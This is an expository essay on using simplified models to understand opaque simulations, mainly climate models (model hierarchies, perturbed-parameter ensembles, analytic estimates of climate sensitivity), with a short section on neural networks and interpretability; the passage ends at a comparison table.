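# Simple analytic models and the understanding of complex computational systems

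## Full simulations, small models and what counts as understanding

A computer simulation is a program that works out, step by step, how a mathematical model behaves. Scientists began writing simulations just after the Second World War, for meteorology and nuclear physics, and now use them in fields from astrophysics to epidemiology, usually because nobody can solve the model's equations on paper. The largest simulations have become hard to understand, even for the people who wrote them. To find out why a simulation behaves as it does, researchers often build a second, much simpler model and reason about that. Some researchers now do the same with artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples and are also hard to understand.

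The full system is the large simulation or trained network that someone wants to understand. A small model is a simplified version of it that a person can solve or follow by hand. A toy model is a small model that keeps one mechanism and is not meant to be realistic in other respects.

### What a simulation computes

The programmers of a climate model start from the physical equations for air and water, which describe continuous change, and replace them with arithmetic on a grid. Each grid cell holds values such as temperature, pressure and wind, and the program updates every cell from its neighbours in short time steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) points out that the computer therefore only approximates the solution of the original equations and never strictly solves them. HadCM3, a model of atmosphere and ocean from the British Met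 Office, moves forward half an hour at a time, so a 400-year run takes about seven million steps.

Clouds and many other important processes are smaller than a climate model's grid cell, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. These formulas contain parameters, which are numbers that theory does not fix and that modellers must set before a run. Jeevanjee, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2017), in *A perspective on climate model hierarchies*, describe a rain scheme so simple that it may have only one parameter, the time that cloud water takes to turn into rain. Comprehensive models have a great many. Gentine, Balwada and colleagues (2026) note in *legoESM* that when modellers tune parameters by repeated runs, the computing time needed rises steeply with the number of parameters.

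Anyone with a simulation's code can read every equation and look up every parameter, yet still not understand its results. The philosopher Claus Beisbart gives an example in *Opacity thought through* (2021). The climate model HadCM3 once projected a rise of 0.44 metres in average sea level between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can have everything she needs to know why it gave that figure: the starting state, the model's equations and good evidence that the program solves them accurately enough. She still cannot say how the figure would change under a different treatment of clouds, or what change would bring it down to 0.32 metres. Beisbart, following the philosopher Alison Hills, takes the ability to make such inferences as the mark of understanding. The scientist lacks it because the equations cannot be solved on paper and the computation has too many steps to follow. Philosophers call this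 condition epistemic opacity.

The difficulty is practical. Jeevanjee and colleagues show rainfall from an atmosphere model built at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in Princeton, run in a simplified setup with fixed sea temperatures. Slight changes to the treatment of rising air, such as dropping the minimum rate at which a rising plume draws in surrounding air, produced strikingly different rainfall patterns. They write that explaining the differences could take years, and that the explanation might be obsolete by then. GFDL did replace the scheme for rising air in the model's next version.

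One could make the change and rerun the model, but Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing time. He cites a figure of about four hours of processor time for one simulated month of a low-resolution HadCM3 on a single chip, or 200 days for a century. He adds that a scientist who cannot infer the answer without waiting for a run lacks the ability in question. That second point seems weaker, since it implies that a fast enough computer would remove the opacity even if the scientist learned nothing more about causes. His better evidence is a 2007 study in which Collins and colleagues reran the Hadley Centre model with altered parameters, found only small changes in warming and in the ocean's uptake of heat, and said their next task was to understand why.

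### Held's case for a hierarchy of models

Climate scientists usually trace this discussion to Isaac Held's 2005 essay *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*. Held, a researcher at GFDL, saw simulation and understanding drifting apart in his field. Scientists simulated the climate with comprehensive models that included as much of it as possible, and tried to understand it with idealized models that reduced a phenomenon to its essentials. He took seriously the doubt that the climate can be understood at all, given that nobody fully understands even idealized nonlinear systems with only a few variables.

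His answer is that people understand a complex system by relating it to simpler ones. For the climate, researchers need a hierarchy of models rather than a single simple system. They add or remove the main sources of complexity from one model to the next and watch how the behaviour changes. Penelope Maher and Edwin Gerber (2019), in *Eos*, compare the hierarchy to a ladder. The lowest rung is the kind of calculation that Svante Arrhenius made in 1896, which treats the planet as one point gaining and losing energy. For the storms and jet streams of the middle latitudes, Lutsko (2018), in *Constructing a Model Hierarchy for the Tropics*, lists the rungs as a two-layer model that runs on a laptop, a dry atmosphere on a sphere, the same atmosphere with water vapour and the heat it releases on condensing, and finally the comprehensive models.

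Held borrowed the idea from molecular biology. He argued that biologists made fast progress on human cells because they could study bacteria, fruit flies and mice, and because evolution ensures that much of what holds in a simpler organism also holds in a more complex one. They also agreed on which organisms to study. Progress would have been far slower if each had worked on a favourite bacterium instead of *E. coli*. Climate scientists lack a comparable set of simpler natural systems. Few other planets have atmospheres, each has its peculiarities, and rotating tanks of fluid in a laboratory cannot reproduce the hardest problems. Climate scientists must therefore build simpler models themselves and, unlike biologists who study fruit flies, persuade colleagues that the designs are worth years of work.

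Held's choice for the *E. coli* of climate models was one that Norman Phillips published in 1956. It has two layers of dry air, simple rules for heating and friction, and a jet stream that keeps breaking up into weather systems. Held later gave the name "fruit fly" to a model that he and Max Suarez had set out in 1994 (Held, 2012). It simulates a dry atmosphere on a rotating sphere, with Earth-like jets and storm tracks but no water vapour or clouds. Both models are turbulent, and Held acknowledges that nobody will understand them in every detail, so they are not small models in the strict sense. They are intermediate models that can test a theory worked out by hand. When Held hears a new theory about the average state of the atmosphere, he asks whether anything in it rules out the fruit fly model. If nothing does, he tests the theory there first.

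A model can attract this sort of shared attention only if it has what Held called elegance. An elegant model captures one source of complexity and is no more elaborate than that requires. Other researchers may disagree with any detail added beyond this, and a model with many such details ends up with two or three users and results that nobody has checked. Comprehensive models do not have to be elegant, because useful forecasts may require a lot of detail and faster computers will make today's versions obsolete anyway. Held concluded, in what he admitted looked like a paradox, that the field needed fewer idealized models but a greater number of comprehensive ones, to sample the many ways of building a simulation.

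Held's practical argument is aimed at people who care only about better simulations. Some parts of a climate model don't require an understanding of the whole model, because modellers can test them alone. For example, they check the code for radiation in clear skies against far more detailed calculations based on laboratory measurements. But there is no agreed formula for rising moist air, so modellers try out ideas from experience, interest and prejudice, and each group's model evolves along its own path through what Held calls "informed random walks". Suppose a model exaggerates a second band of tropical rain in the eastern Pacific, a common fault. A modeller who knows which aspect of the rising-air scheme produces the band has somewhere to start. She can also see why a rival model does better without converting one model into the other piece by piece.

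By 2017, according to Jeevanjee and colleagues, many groups had adopted a moist model by Dargan Frierson that Held had put forward as an example, but there was still no equally elegant model with interactive clouds, which Held had also asked for. They also report that the large uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that follows a given rise in carbon dioxide, does not shrink in simplified models. In one highly idealized set-up, changing only the size of the simulated region altered the estimated sensitivity by a factor of two. Simplifying a problem therefore does not always make it tractable, and in 2026 Gentine and colleagues still described clouds as a main source of uncertainty. Their system offers more than 160 interchangeable schemes in one code, which should make it much easier to move between models of different complexity, but it does not settle the harder part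 of Held's request, which was to agree on the models everyone should study.

### Three tests of understanding

Jeevanjee and colleagues suggest that understanding something like the climate probably means having simple models of a few quantities whose mechanisms researchers can confirm all the way up the model hierarchy. Combined with Beisbart's account, this gives three working tests. Someone understands a full system in some respect if she can predict what a parameter change will do before rerunning the system, explain why, and say where her explanation stops holding.

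Each demand guards against a different failure. A surrogate, which is a model fitted to a full system's inputs and outputs that needs little computation to run, may give an accurate forecast without a reason for it. A plausible story about mechanisms may never yield a definite forecast. Limits must be stated because a small model leaves things out on purpose, and its user should know when the omissions begin to matter.

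Held's discussion of the fruit fly contains a case where one can try all three. Air rises near the equator, flows towards the poles at height and sinks in the subtropics, a circuit that meteorologists call the Hadley cell. In the simplest theories the air aloft conserves angular momentum and so picks up a strong wind from the west, while friction keeps the wind near the ground weak. If the top of the cell rises, the same difference in wind extends over a greater depth, and wind changes more gently with height. On a rotating planet that goes with a weaker temperature contrast between latitudes. The cell can then reach further towards the poles before it uses up the available contrast or breaks into storms. The height H of the cell and the planet's rotation rate Ω matter mainly through a single combination,

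gH / (Ωa)²

where g is the acceleration of gravity and a the planet's radius. Slowing the rotation by 10 per cent should therefore act much like raising the top of the cell by about 23 per cent, and both should move the circulation polewards. When Held slowed the fruit fly's rotation modestly, the winds did move that way.

Held doubts that this mechanism is the key to the poleward expansion that comprehensive models show as the climate warms. Another known limit of the fruit fly model is that small errors grow only about half as fast in it as in more realistic models, perhaps because it has no condensing water.

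He is less satisfied with the explanation for the effect of surface friction. A smoother surface moves the circulation polewards in both the fruit fly model and comprehensive models, so the direction of the change is reliable. Held and two colleagues published an explanation in 2007, but he does not think they understand this effect as well as that of rotation. Understanding is a matter of degree, and scientists can have better grounds for a prediction than for their explanation of it.

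### Neural networks as full systems

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence coded as numbers, into an output through successive layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The number of neurons in a layer is its width.

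Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start at random, and the network's first outputs are useless. A number called the loss measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples, and training lowers it by gradient descent: the program calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. With θ for all the weights together and L for the loss, one step is

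θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where ∇L, the gradient, collects those responses and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The learning rate and the width are hyperparameters, settings that people choose before training starts.

A network with a single weight w shows why such a choice matters. The network multiplies its input by w, and its only training example is an input of 2 with a correct output of 6, so w should become 3. If the loss is the squared error (2w − 6)², the gradient is 8(w − 3), and each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance between w and 3 by 1 − 8η. A learning rate of 0.05 cuts the distance by 40 per cent per step. Any rate above 0.25 makes w overshoot by more each time, and training fails. These results follow from the algebra, without a training run. The calculation no longer holds if a second layer adds another weight, because the loss then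 depends on the product of the two weights and the distance no longer shrinks by a fixed factor.

Real networks are vastly larger, but their workings are no more hidden than a climate model's. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is already emerging. They stress that the equations of training are explicit and that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and they see the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity. Beisbart would call the same condition opacity, because he uses the word to mean difficulty in understanding, not missing information, so the disagreement is only verbal.

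A neural network is only partly like a simulation. Climate modellers write physics into their program and know what each variable stands for. The builders of a network specify its layers and its learning rule, but what it learns to compute also depends on the data. Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write down a function that tells dogs from cats given the brightness of each pixel. People train networks because they cannot write such functions, and they still cannot interpret the working function that training produces. A theory of networks has to account for the structure of the data as well as the equations, and so far no one has found a simple description of that structure.

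Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network by the internal mechanisms that produce its outputs. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. A layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is often a direction in that space, and moving along it means that more of the property is present. Researchers then ask how successive layers combine features into a procedure that a person could follow. These are working assumptions, and Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a feature among the field's open problems.

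Researchers can also rerun a network in two ways. They can train it again with a different learning rate, width or set of examples. This repeats every step of gradient descent and shows how learning responds to the change, much as rerunning a climate model with a new parameter shows how the climate responds. Or they can keep the weights fixed and run the trained network on new inputs, somewhat like starting a finished climate model from different weather. This takes far less computation and shows what that one network does. The distinction matters for explanations because training again from a new random start gives different weights, so an account of particular neurons in one network may fail for another trained the same way. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that large networks trained from different starts tend to arrive at similar internal representations, but there is no single accepted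 way to measure how similar two representations are.

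## Thousands of reruns of one climate model

Climate scientists usually express climate sensitivity as the eventual rise in average surface temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide. Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues note in *Are General Circulation Models Obsolete?* (2022) that the range of estimates has hardly narrowed since a well-known American report of 1979. In the early 2000s, two overlapping teams of mainly British researchers tried to measure how much of the uncertainty came from the parameters of a single model. One team ran 53 versions of the model with altered parameters, and the other ran more than 400.

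An ensemble is a set of runs of one simulation with different parameters or starting conditions. If the parameters differ, it is a perturbed-parameter ensemble. These two are probably the best-documented attempts to learn about a large simulation by rerunning it.

### Why nobody knows the right settings for clouds

Both teams used HadAM3, the atmospheric part of the Met Office's HadCM3, and replaced the ocean part with a single layer of water to save computing time. Each grid cell measures 3.75 degrees of longitude by 2.5 of latitude, or roughly 400 by 280 kilometres at the equator. Even a large thundercloud is far smaller than that, so the model represents clouds only with simplified formulas. Balaji and colleagues point out that turbulent air has no natural gap between large and small motions, so the available computing power determines where modellers draw the line between what they compute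 and what they approximate.

The parameters in such formulas rarely correspond to anything an instrument could measure. As a plume of warm, moist air rises, it draws in drier surrounding air that dilutes it, a process called entrainment. Real plumes all mix differently, but HadAM3 has one entrainment coefficient for all of them. Experts consulted by the Met Office's Hadley Centre gave 0.6, 3 and 9 as its low, standard and high values, a fifteenfold range. They put the relative humidity at which cloud starts to form in a cell anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent. This threshold can be below 100 per cent because some of the air in a cell is moister than the cell's average.

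### One parameter at a time

James Murphy and colleagues at the Hadley Centre published the first of the two ensembles in 2004. HadAM3 has about 100 parameters, and experts chose 29 that control important processes too small for the grid. Murphy's team changed these one at a time to make 52 altered versions, then ran them all, along with the standard version, at both present-day and doubled carbon dioxide levels.

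To say anything about combinations of changes, they assumed that the separate effects add up. They did the adding in terms of the feedback parameter λ, the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. Warming stops when this loss balances Q, the heat that the added carbon dioxide traps, so

ΔT = Q / λ

With Q at about 3.7 watts per square metre and λ at about 1.08, the standard model warms by 3.4 °C. Suppose two parameter changes each lower λ by 0.3. Either change alone gives 3.7/0.78, or 4.7 °C, and both together give 3.7/0.48, or 7.7 °C. Each change alone therefore adds 1.3 °C of warming, but both together add 4.3 °C, which is more than the sum of their separate effects even though their effects on λ simply add.

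The team used this assumption to predict the results of four million random combinations they had never run. They gave more weight to combinations whose predicted present-day climate was closer to the real one. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, gives the resulting 5 to 95 per cent range as 2.4 to 5.4 °C.

Murphy's team checked the shortcut against 13 actual runs with several parameters changed, found a typical error in λ of about 0.15, and allowed for it in their range. Near the standard model, an error of that size matters little, shifting a sensitivity of 3.4 °C to between 3.0 and 4.0 °C. Where λ is 0.48, the same error shifts a sensitivity of 7.7 °C to between 5.9 and 11.2 °C. The 13 test runs had sensitivities between 3.1 and 4.9 °C, so they hardly tested the shortcut at high sensitivities, where an error in λ matters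 most.

### Parameters in combination

Dropping the assumption takes many more runs. The project climateprediction.net got them by having members of the public run the model on their idle home computers. By the time *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response* (Stainforth, Aina and colleagues, 2005) reported the first results, more than 90,000 people in over 140 countries had registered. Each participant downloaded the full model with one set of parameters and starting conditions, and their computer sent back the results of 45 simulated years.

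Those years fell into three phases of 15. In the first, the program held sea temperatures fixed and worked out how much heat ocean currents would have to carry to keep them there. It then let the sea temperatures vary with carbon dioxide unchanged, to check that the climate stayed steady, and finally doubled the carbon dioxide. Since 15 years are too few for the warming to finish, the researchers fitted a curve to it,

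ΔT(t) = ΔT_final (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where t is the time since the doubling and τ sets how quickly the version responds. If τ is ten years, for example, the run ends with 78 per cent of its eventual warming. Stainforth and colleagues judged the extra uncertainty from this step to be small, even for the most sensitive versions.

The team varied six parameters related to clouds and rain: the entrainment coefficient, the humidity at which cloud forms, the amount of cloud water needed before rain starts, the rate at which it then turns to rain, the speed at which ice falls, and the cloud cover of a saturated cell. The first five took three values each and the last took two. The analysis began with 2,578 simulations, of which 2,017 were distinct and the rest were repeats to check that different home computers gave the same answers. The team threw out faulty runs and runs whose temperature drifted,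 then averaged the runs with the same parameter values, which left 414 versions of the model. In six of these, a known flaw in the simplified ocean made the climate cool after the doubling, so the team left them out too.

The sensitivities of the rest ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 °C. Most were close to the standard model's 3.4 °C, but 4.2 per cent were above 8 °C, and no comprehensive climate model had produced such values before. To see whether observations ruled out any versions, Stainforth and colleagues compared each version's annual averages with measurements of temperature, air pressure, rainfall and two kinds of heat flow between sea and air. Every version matched the measurements at least as well as some of the other climate models then in use, so the researchers rejected none.

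The figure of 4.2 per cent depends on which parameters the team chose to vary and how far, so it is not a probability. It drops to zero when the runs with altered entrainment are left out. Stainforth and colleagues said they could not offer a probability distribution. The cluster around 3.4 °C is no better as evidence about the real climate, because small changes to a model with that sensitivity will mostly give similar values.

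### What limits the method

Six parameters with three values each would make 3⁶ = 729 combinations, but one parameter took only two values, so there were 486. The 414 stable versions cover 85 per cent of them. For Murphy's 29 parameters, the same calculation gives 3²⁹, or about 7 × 10¹³, which is somewhat too high because a few of the 29 were on/off switches. Rodwell and Palmer (2007), in *Using NWP to assess climate models* (NWP is numerical weather prediction), counted the actual options for 23 of them and still got about 15 billion combinations, or more than 160,000 runs for every participant in climateprediction.net. Newer models have many more settings. *Tuning Earth System Models Without Integrating to Statistical Equilibrium* reports that the settings file for the atmosphere in one current American model lists 1,065 parameters.

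Changing one parameter at a time avoids this explosion but cannot reveal interactions, where the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. Twenty-nine parameters form 406 pairs and 3,654 groups of three, and any of these might interact. To test how much this matters, Stainforth and colleagues added up the changes in λ from runs with a single altered parameter and compared the totals with runs that combined the alterations. The sums systematically underestimated the sensitivity, and over 20 per cent of them were off by more than two standard errors. A modeller who changed only one parameter at a time would have thought the extreme versions less likely than they were.

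Another problem is that simulated weather is chaotic. Tiny differences in starting conditions grow, so two runs with the same parameters give slightly different average climates. Averaging over several runs reduces this scatter, but slowly. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages of n runs at each of two settings has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Detecting an effect half as large as σ at two standard errors therefore takes 32 runs at each setting. Climateprediction.net had fewer than three stable runs per version. This was enough for global temperature, which the parameters affected much more than the weather did, but regional rainfall and air pressure are far noisier.

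In *Association of parameter, software, and hardware variation with large-scale behavior*, Knight, Knight and colleagues (2007) later examined more than 57,000 runs from the project. They found that the type of computer and software also affected the results, about as much as a change in starting conditions would.

More computing power helps with the first three difficulties but not with compensating errors, where two mistakes cancel so that different settings fit the same data. Suppose clouds cover 60 per cent of the sky in one model and reflect half the sunlight that hits them, while in another they cover 50 per cent and reflect 60 per cent. Clouds reflect 30 per cent of all sunlight in both models, so satellite measurements of the total alone cannot show which is right. If warming then shrinks the cloud cover by two percentage points in each, the share of sunlight reflected falls by 1.0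 percentage point in the first model and 1.2 in the second, so the second warms more. Climate modellers call this problem equifinality, and *Understanding Perturbed Parameter Ensemble Sensitivities Using A Contrastive Learning Approach* (2026) still treats it as a basic difficulty in tuning a climate model.

### Were the extreme versions realistic?

Newspapers and broadcasters reported that the world could warm by 11 °C. Within days, the climate scientists Schmidt and Rahmstorf (2005) objected in *11ºC warming, climate crisis in 10 years?* that the test against observations was too weak to support this. The test used only annual averages of the present climate, so no version of the model had to reproduce any change in climate, not even the change between summer and winter. They expected most of the extreme versions to fail once someone checked the seasons.

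Another argument against the high values needed no climate model. At the height of the last ice age the planet was about 5.5 °C colder, and ice sheets, dust and lower greenhouse gas levels had reduced its heating by about 6.6 watts per square metre. This comes to roughly 0.8 °C for each watt per square metre, or about 3 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the sensitivity were 6 °C, either the cooling must have been twice as large as the evidence indicates or the change in heating half as large. The argument assumes that the planet responds to cooling much as it does to warming, which may be only roughly true. Still, it was stronger evidence against the high values than the annual averages had been.

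The critics were largely right about the seasons. The IPCC cites a 2006 study by Knutti and colleagues, who went back to the climateprediction.net runs and found that most of the highly sensitive versions exaggerated the seasonal swing in temperature. Their range for climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 6.4 °C. Piani and colleagues had used other features of the present climate in the same runs and got 2.2 to 6.8 °C. Both upper limits are well below 11 °C but above the 5.4 °C that Murphy's team had found by assuming additive effects. All three ranges come from one climate model, and the IPCC attributes their differences to which parameters the researchers varied, how far the experts allowed those parameters to vary, and how the researchers used the observations.

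Other researchers traced the extremes mostly to one parameter, entrainment. Knight and colleagues associated it with 30 per cent of the variation in sensitivity, although in their larger ensemble both low and high values could make the model very sensitive. The pattern was simpler in the 2005 results. Mark Rodwell of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts recalls in *The benefits of a seamless approach to prediction* that he and Stainforth checked every version with a sensitivity above 6 °C. All had the entrainment coefficient at a fifth of its standard value.

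The physical reason is that a plume that takes in little dry air carries more moisture to great heights, where water vapour is an effective greenhouse gas, and the effect grows as the climate warms. Low clouds offset part of this effect by reflecting more sunlight, by an amount that depends on the parameters for cloud formation. This also helps explain why the combined effect of several changes was not the sum of their separate effects.

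Rodwell and Palmer used weather forecasts to test the low entrainment value. A forecast starts from the observed state of the atmosphere. If a model's physics are right, its sources of heating and cooling should nearly balance in the first few hours, averaged over many forecasts. A steady imbalance is a sign of error, and it appears before other parts of the model can compensate for it. Rodwell and Palmer cut entrainment to a fifth of its standard value in their centre's forecasting model and ran forecasts for January 2005. Over the Amazon, the rising air heated the atmosphere much too strongly, with nothing to balance it. Worldwide, the altered model had an error score of 1.27, against 0.90 for the standard model.

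They then tested the altered model on present-day climate, much as the 2005 study had done, and it passed. Its error was 1.39 times that of the standard model, lower than that of some versions Stainforth and colleagues had accepted. This is a clear case of compensating errors, but in a different model from HadAM3, so Rodwell and Palmer did not claim to have ruled out the high sensitivities. Rodwell later commented that if the result also held for the Met Office model, the highest sensitivity could fall by half.

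The reruns showed that a respectable climate model could be far more sensitive than any seen before, and that the effects of changing parameters one at a time were a misleading guide to the effects of changing them together. Murphy's team had also tried the low entrainment value, but only with everything else at standard settings. Without the larger ensemble, Rodwell and Palmer would have had little reason to single out this parameter. However, the explanation came from reasoning about moisture in a rising plume, not from the reruns, and the best evidence against the low value came from short forecasts designed to isolate one process.

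### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now routinely vary many parameters together. In *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles*, Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues (2026) describe global climate ensembles with 3 to more than 70 altered parameters. They work with such ensembles themselves and argue that these should get a larger share of computing time, most of which now goes to more detailed models and finer grids.

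Researchers also choose runs differently now. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) uses Latin hypercube sampling to vary 31 parameters for convection, cloud droplets and ice, and airborne particles. For 100 runs, this method divides each parameter's range into 100 intervals and uses each interval once, in random combinations. Each parameter then takes 100 different values instead of three, without any more runs. A full grid of three values for each of the 31 parameters would need about 6 × 10¹⁴ runs.

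Modellers then usually fit a surrogate, called an emulator, to estimate the results at settings nobody has run. Carslaw and colleagues say that five to ten runs per parameter are typically enough, which for 31 parameters means 155 to 310. This depends on the model responding fairly smoothly. Thirty-one parameters form 465 pairs, so 310 runs cannot measure every pairwise interaction separately, and fitting the emulator requires assuming that most are weak or follow a simple pattern. The number of runs is still the bottleneck. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) puts the usual limit at a few hundred, in ensembles that may vary up to hundreds of parameters.

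Modellers also use current ensembles to find structural error, meaning faults in a model's formulas, which was not a purpose of the early ensembles. If no combination of parameters reproduces the observations, the formulas must be at fault. Another sign of a fault is that the settings that fit one set of observations fail to fit another. Carslaw and colleagues recommend using ensembles to find such faults so that modellers do not hide them by tuning parameters to compensate.

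Stainforth has since studied parameter uncertainty in a system with only a few variables, where large ensembles take little computation (De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth, 2025, *Micro- and Macroparametric Uncertainty in Climate Change Prediction*).

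## Global warming estimated with a few equations

Rerunning HadAM3 with different parameters gave climate sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5 °C, but it did not explain why doubling carbon dioxide should warm the planet by a few degrees rather than a tenth of a degree or fifty. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald of GFDL had already found a reason using a far smaller model. In 1967 they published what Jeevanjee (2023), in *Climate sensitivity from radiative-convective equilibrium*, calls the first credible estimate of climate sensitivity, 2 to 3 °C.

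### One column of air

Manabe and Wetherald treated the atmosphere as a single column of air with globally averaged properties. They left out continents, winds, seasons and changes in clouds. They kept convection, the rising of warm air, and a detailed calculation of how water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb and emit infrared radiation at different wavelengths. They also assumed that relative humidity, the water vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold, stays the same as the climate warms. Air can hold about 7 per cent more vapour for each degree of warming, so at fixed relative humidity a warmer atmosphere contains more vapour.

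They still needed a computer for the radiation. Jeevanjee, who was also lead author of the 2017 article on model hierarchies, has reduced the problem to formulas that fit on a chalkboard. He begins with sunlight, which reaches the Earth's orbit at 1,360 watts per square metre. The planet catches it over a disc but has the surface of a sphere, which is four times as large, and reflects about 30 per cent. It therefore absorbs

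1360 × 0.7 / 4 ≈ 240 watts per square metre

and in a steady climate it must send the same amount back to space. A black body, meaning an object that absorbs and emits radiation perfectly, emits σT⁴, where T is its temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. It gives off 240 watts per square metre at 255 K, or −18 °C.

The Earth's surface averages 288 K. It can be warmer than 255 K because most of the radiation that escapes comes from greenhouse gases in the colder air above. The size of the difference depends on convection. If one ignores convection and lets a single layer of air exchange heat with the ground by radiation alone, the surface comes out at 303 K, which is 15 degrees too warm. The real surface also cools by evaporation. Moist air rises, its vapour condenses, and the heat this releases can radiate to space from high up. Rising air expands and cools, and convection keeps the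 lower atmosphere, called the troposphere, near an average cooling of 6.5 °C per kilometre of height. If the radiation leaves from about 5 kilometres up, the surface temperature is

255 + 6.5 × 5 = 287.5 K

The result is close to 288 K partly because of the choice of 5 kilometres, the height with half of the atmosphere's mass below it. Another kilometre would add 6.5 degrees to the estimate. Climate scientists call this balance radiative-convective equilibrium. In it, convection links the temperature of the air to that of the surface, so the two warm together.

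### Forcing divided by feedback

The chalkboard estimate uses the same formula as Murphy's team, ΔT = Q/λ. Q, which climate scientists call the forcing, is the drop in radiation escaping to space when carbon dioxide doubles and the surface temperature stays the same.

Murphy's team took λ from runs of the full model. On the chalkboard one can estimate both numbers from the physics of the gases.

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation most strongly around a wavenumber of 667 waves per centimetre. There the gas is so opaque that only radiation from the stratosphere, the cold layer above the troposphere, reaches space. Far from 667 the gas is transparent and radiation from the surface passes through. In between, absorption halves with about every 7 units of wavenumber away from 667. If the amount of carbon dioxide doubles, each edge of the opaque band therefore moves outwards by about 7 units,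 and 14 units of the spectrum switch from surface radiation to stratospheric radiation. The surface at 288 K emits about 0.41 watts per square metre in each unit, and the stratosphere at 210 K emits about 0.12. The planet's emission therefore falls by 14 × 0.29, or roughly 4 watts per square metre.

A second doubling would move the edges by another 7 units, which is why each doubling adds about the same forcing. The argument is better at explaining this pattern than at giving the exact number. Jeevanjee notes that his estimate ignores clouds, the cooling of the stratosphere and the overlap between carbon dioxide and water vapour. Each changes the forcing by 20 to 30 per cent, but the effects happen to offset one another. Detailed calculations give 3.7 to 4 watts per square metre, and this section uses the lower value.

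The crudest way to estimate λ is to treat the planet as a black body at 255 K. Its emission, σT⁴, rises by 4σT³, or about 3.8 watts per square metre, for each degree of warming. Dividing the forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre by this figure gives a warming of about 1 °C, a third of the usual estimate.

### Why water vapour nearly doubles the warming

At a given wavelength, most of the infrared radiation that reaches space comes from the level where the molecules overhead have a combined absorbing area about equal to the area of the air column. Molecules higher up have a clear path to space but are few, while those lower down are plentiful but the molecules above them absorb most of what they emit. Jeevanjee treats all of the escaping radiation as coming from this emission level, so the temperature there determines how much escapes.

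At a wavelength where water vapour is opaque, the emission level may lie where the air is at, say, 240 K. If relative humidity is fixed, temperature determines how much vapour the air contains. When the surface warms by one degree, convection warms the air above it, and the height at which the air is at 240 K rises by about 150 metres. The air above that height still ranges from 240 K down to the temperature at the top of the troposphere, so it contains nearly the same amount of vapour as before. The emission level therefore rises too and stays at 240 K, so the radiation to space at this wavelength does not increase even though the surface and the air are warmer.

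Jeevanjee calls this Simpson's law, after the meteorologist George Simpson, who described the effect in 1928. Simpson soon dropped the idea as too simple, because a planet whose vapour was opaque at every wavelength could not shed extra heat and would keep warming. According to Koll, Jeevanjee and Lutsko, in *An Analytic Model for the Clear-Sky Longwave Feedback*, no one resolved the puzzle until 2010, when William Ingram treated the transparent part of the spectrum separately.

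That part, the atmospheric window, runs from a wavenumber of about 750 to 1,200. The surface radiates through it almost directly to space. For each degree of warming, a black surface at 288 K emits 5.4 watts per square metre more, and about 37 per cent of this increase falls in the window. So λ is about 2.0 instead of 3.8, and the warming becomes 3.7/2.0, or 1.9 °C. Manabe and Wetherald had found by computer that water vapour about doubles the sensitivity. In the chalkboard version, this happens because the vapour blocks the planet's extra emission over much of the spectrum.

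The edges of the window are not sharp. Jeevanjee puts the lower edge at 750 to get round numbers, but the usual choice is 800, which lowers λ to about 1.75 and raises the warming to 2.1 °C. Climate models and observations give a λ between 1.8 and 2.2 for cloudless skies, so the chalkboard estimate is accurate only to within the uncertainty from choosing the window's edges.

### Checking the formulas against detailed calculations

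The window argument leaves out two effects that roughly cancel in the total. The real window is partly blocked, and the air emits somewhat more as it warms. Earlier studies had found that the surface supplies only about 60 per cent of the planet's extra emission under clear skies, with regional values between 50 and 90 per cent.

In 2023 Koll and colleagues added the missing parts, with one formula for the surface and three for the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide is evenly mixed, so its emission level stays at a fixed air pressure, and the air there warms with the surface and emits more. Water vapour also departs slightly from Simpson's law. As its emission level rises into thinner air, the molecules collide less often and absorb less well, so more of them must lie overhead, and the level warms by about 0.2 degrees for each degree of warming at the surface. The last formula covers water vapour's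 weak absorption across the whole window, which matters mainly in hot, humid air and slightly reduces the planet's ability to shed heat.

Koll and colleagues first checked the formulas against a line-by-line calculation. A gas absorbs radiation in a huge number of narrow spectral lines, which the formulas replace with smooth curves. The line-by-line program instead treats about 250,000 wavenumbers separately. The team ran it for surface temperatures from 250 to 330 K, in humid and dry air, with and without carbon dioxide. Each of the four formulas contained one constant to correct for a simplified integral, and the team chose these constants to match the results for humid air with carbon dioxide. They kept the same constants for the other three combinations, so those comparisons tested the formulas independently. The formulas reproduced most of the changes in λ with temperature, humidity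 and carbon dioxide. In humid air, for example, λ falls as the surface warms towards 310 K, because the window closes. A hot, humid climate would therefore be more sensitive than the present one. Above about 320 K, the simplified temperature profile is no longer accurate enough.

The second comparison was with HadGEM2, a later Met Office climate model. The figures are global averages for clear skies, in watts per square metre per degree of warming.

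| Source of extra emission | HadGEM2 | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 1.36 | 1.54 |
| Atmosphere | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Total | 2.15 | 2.16 |

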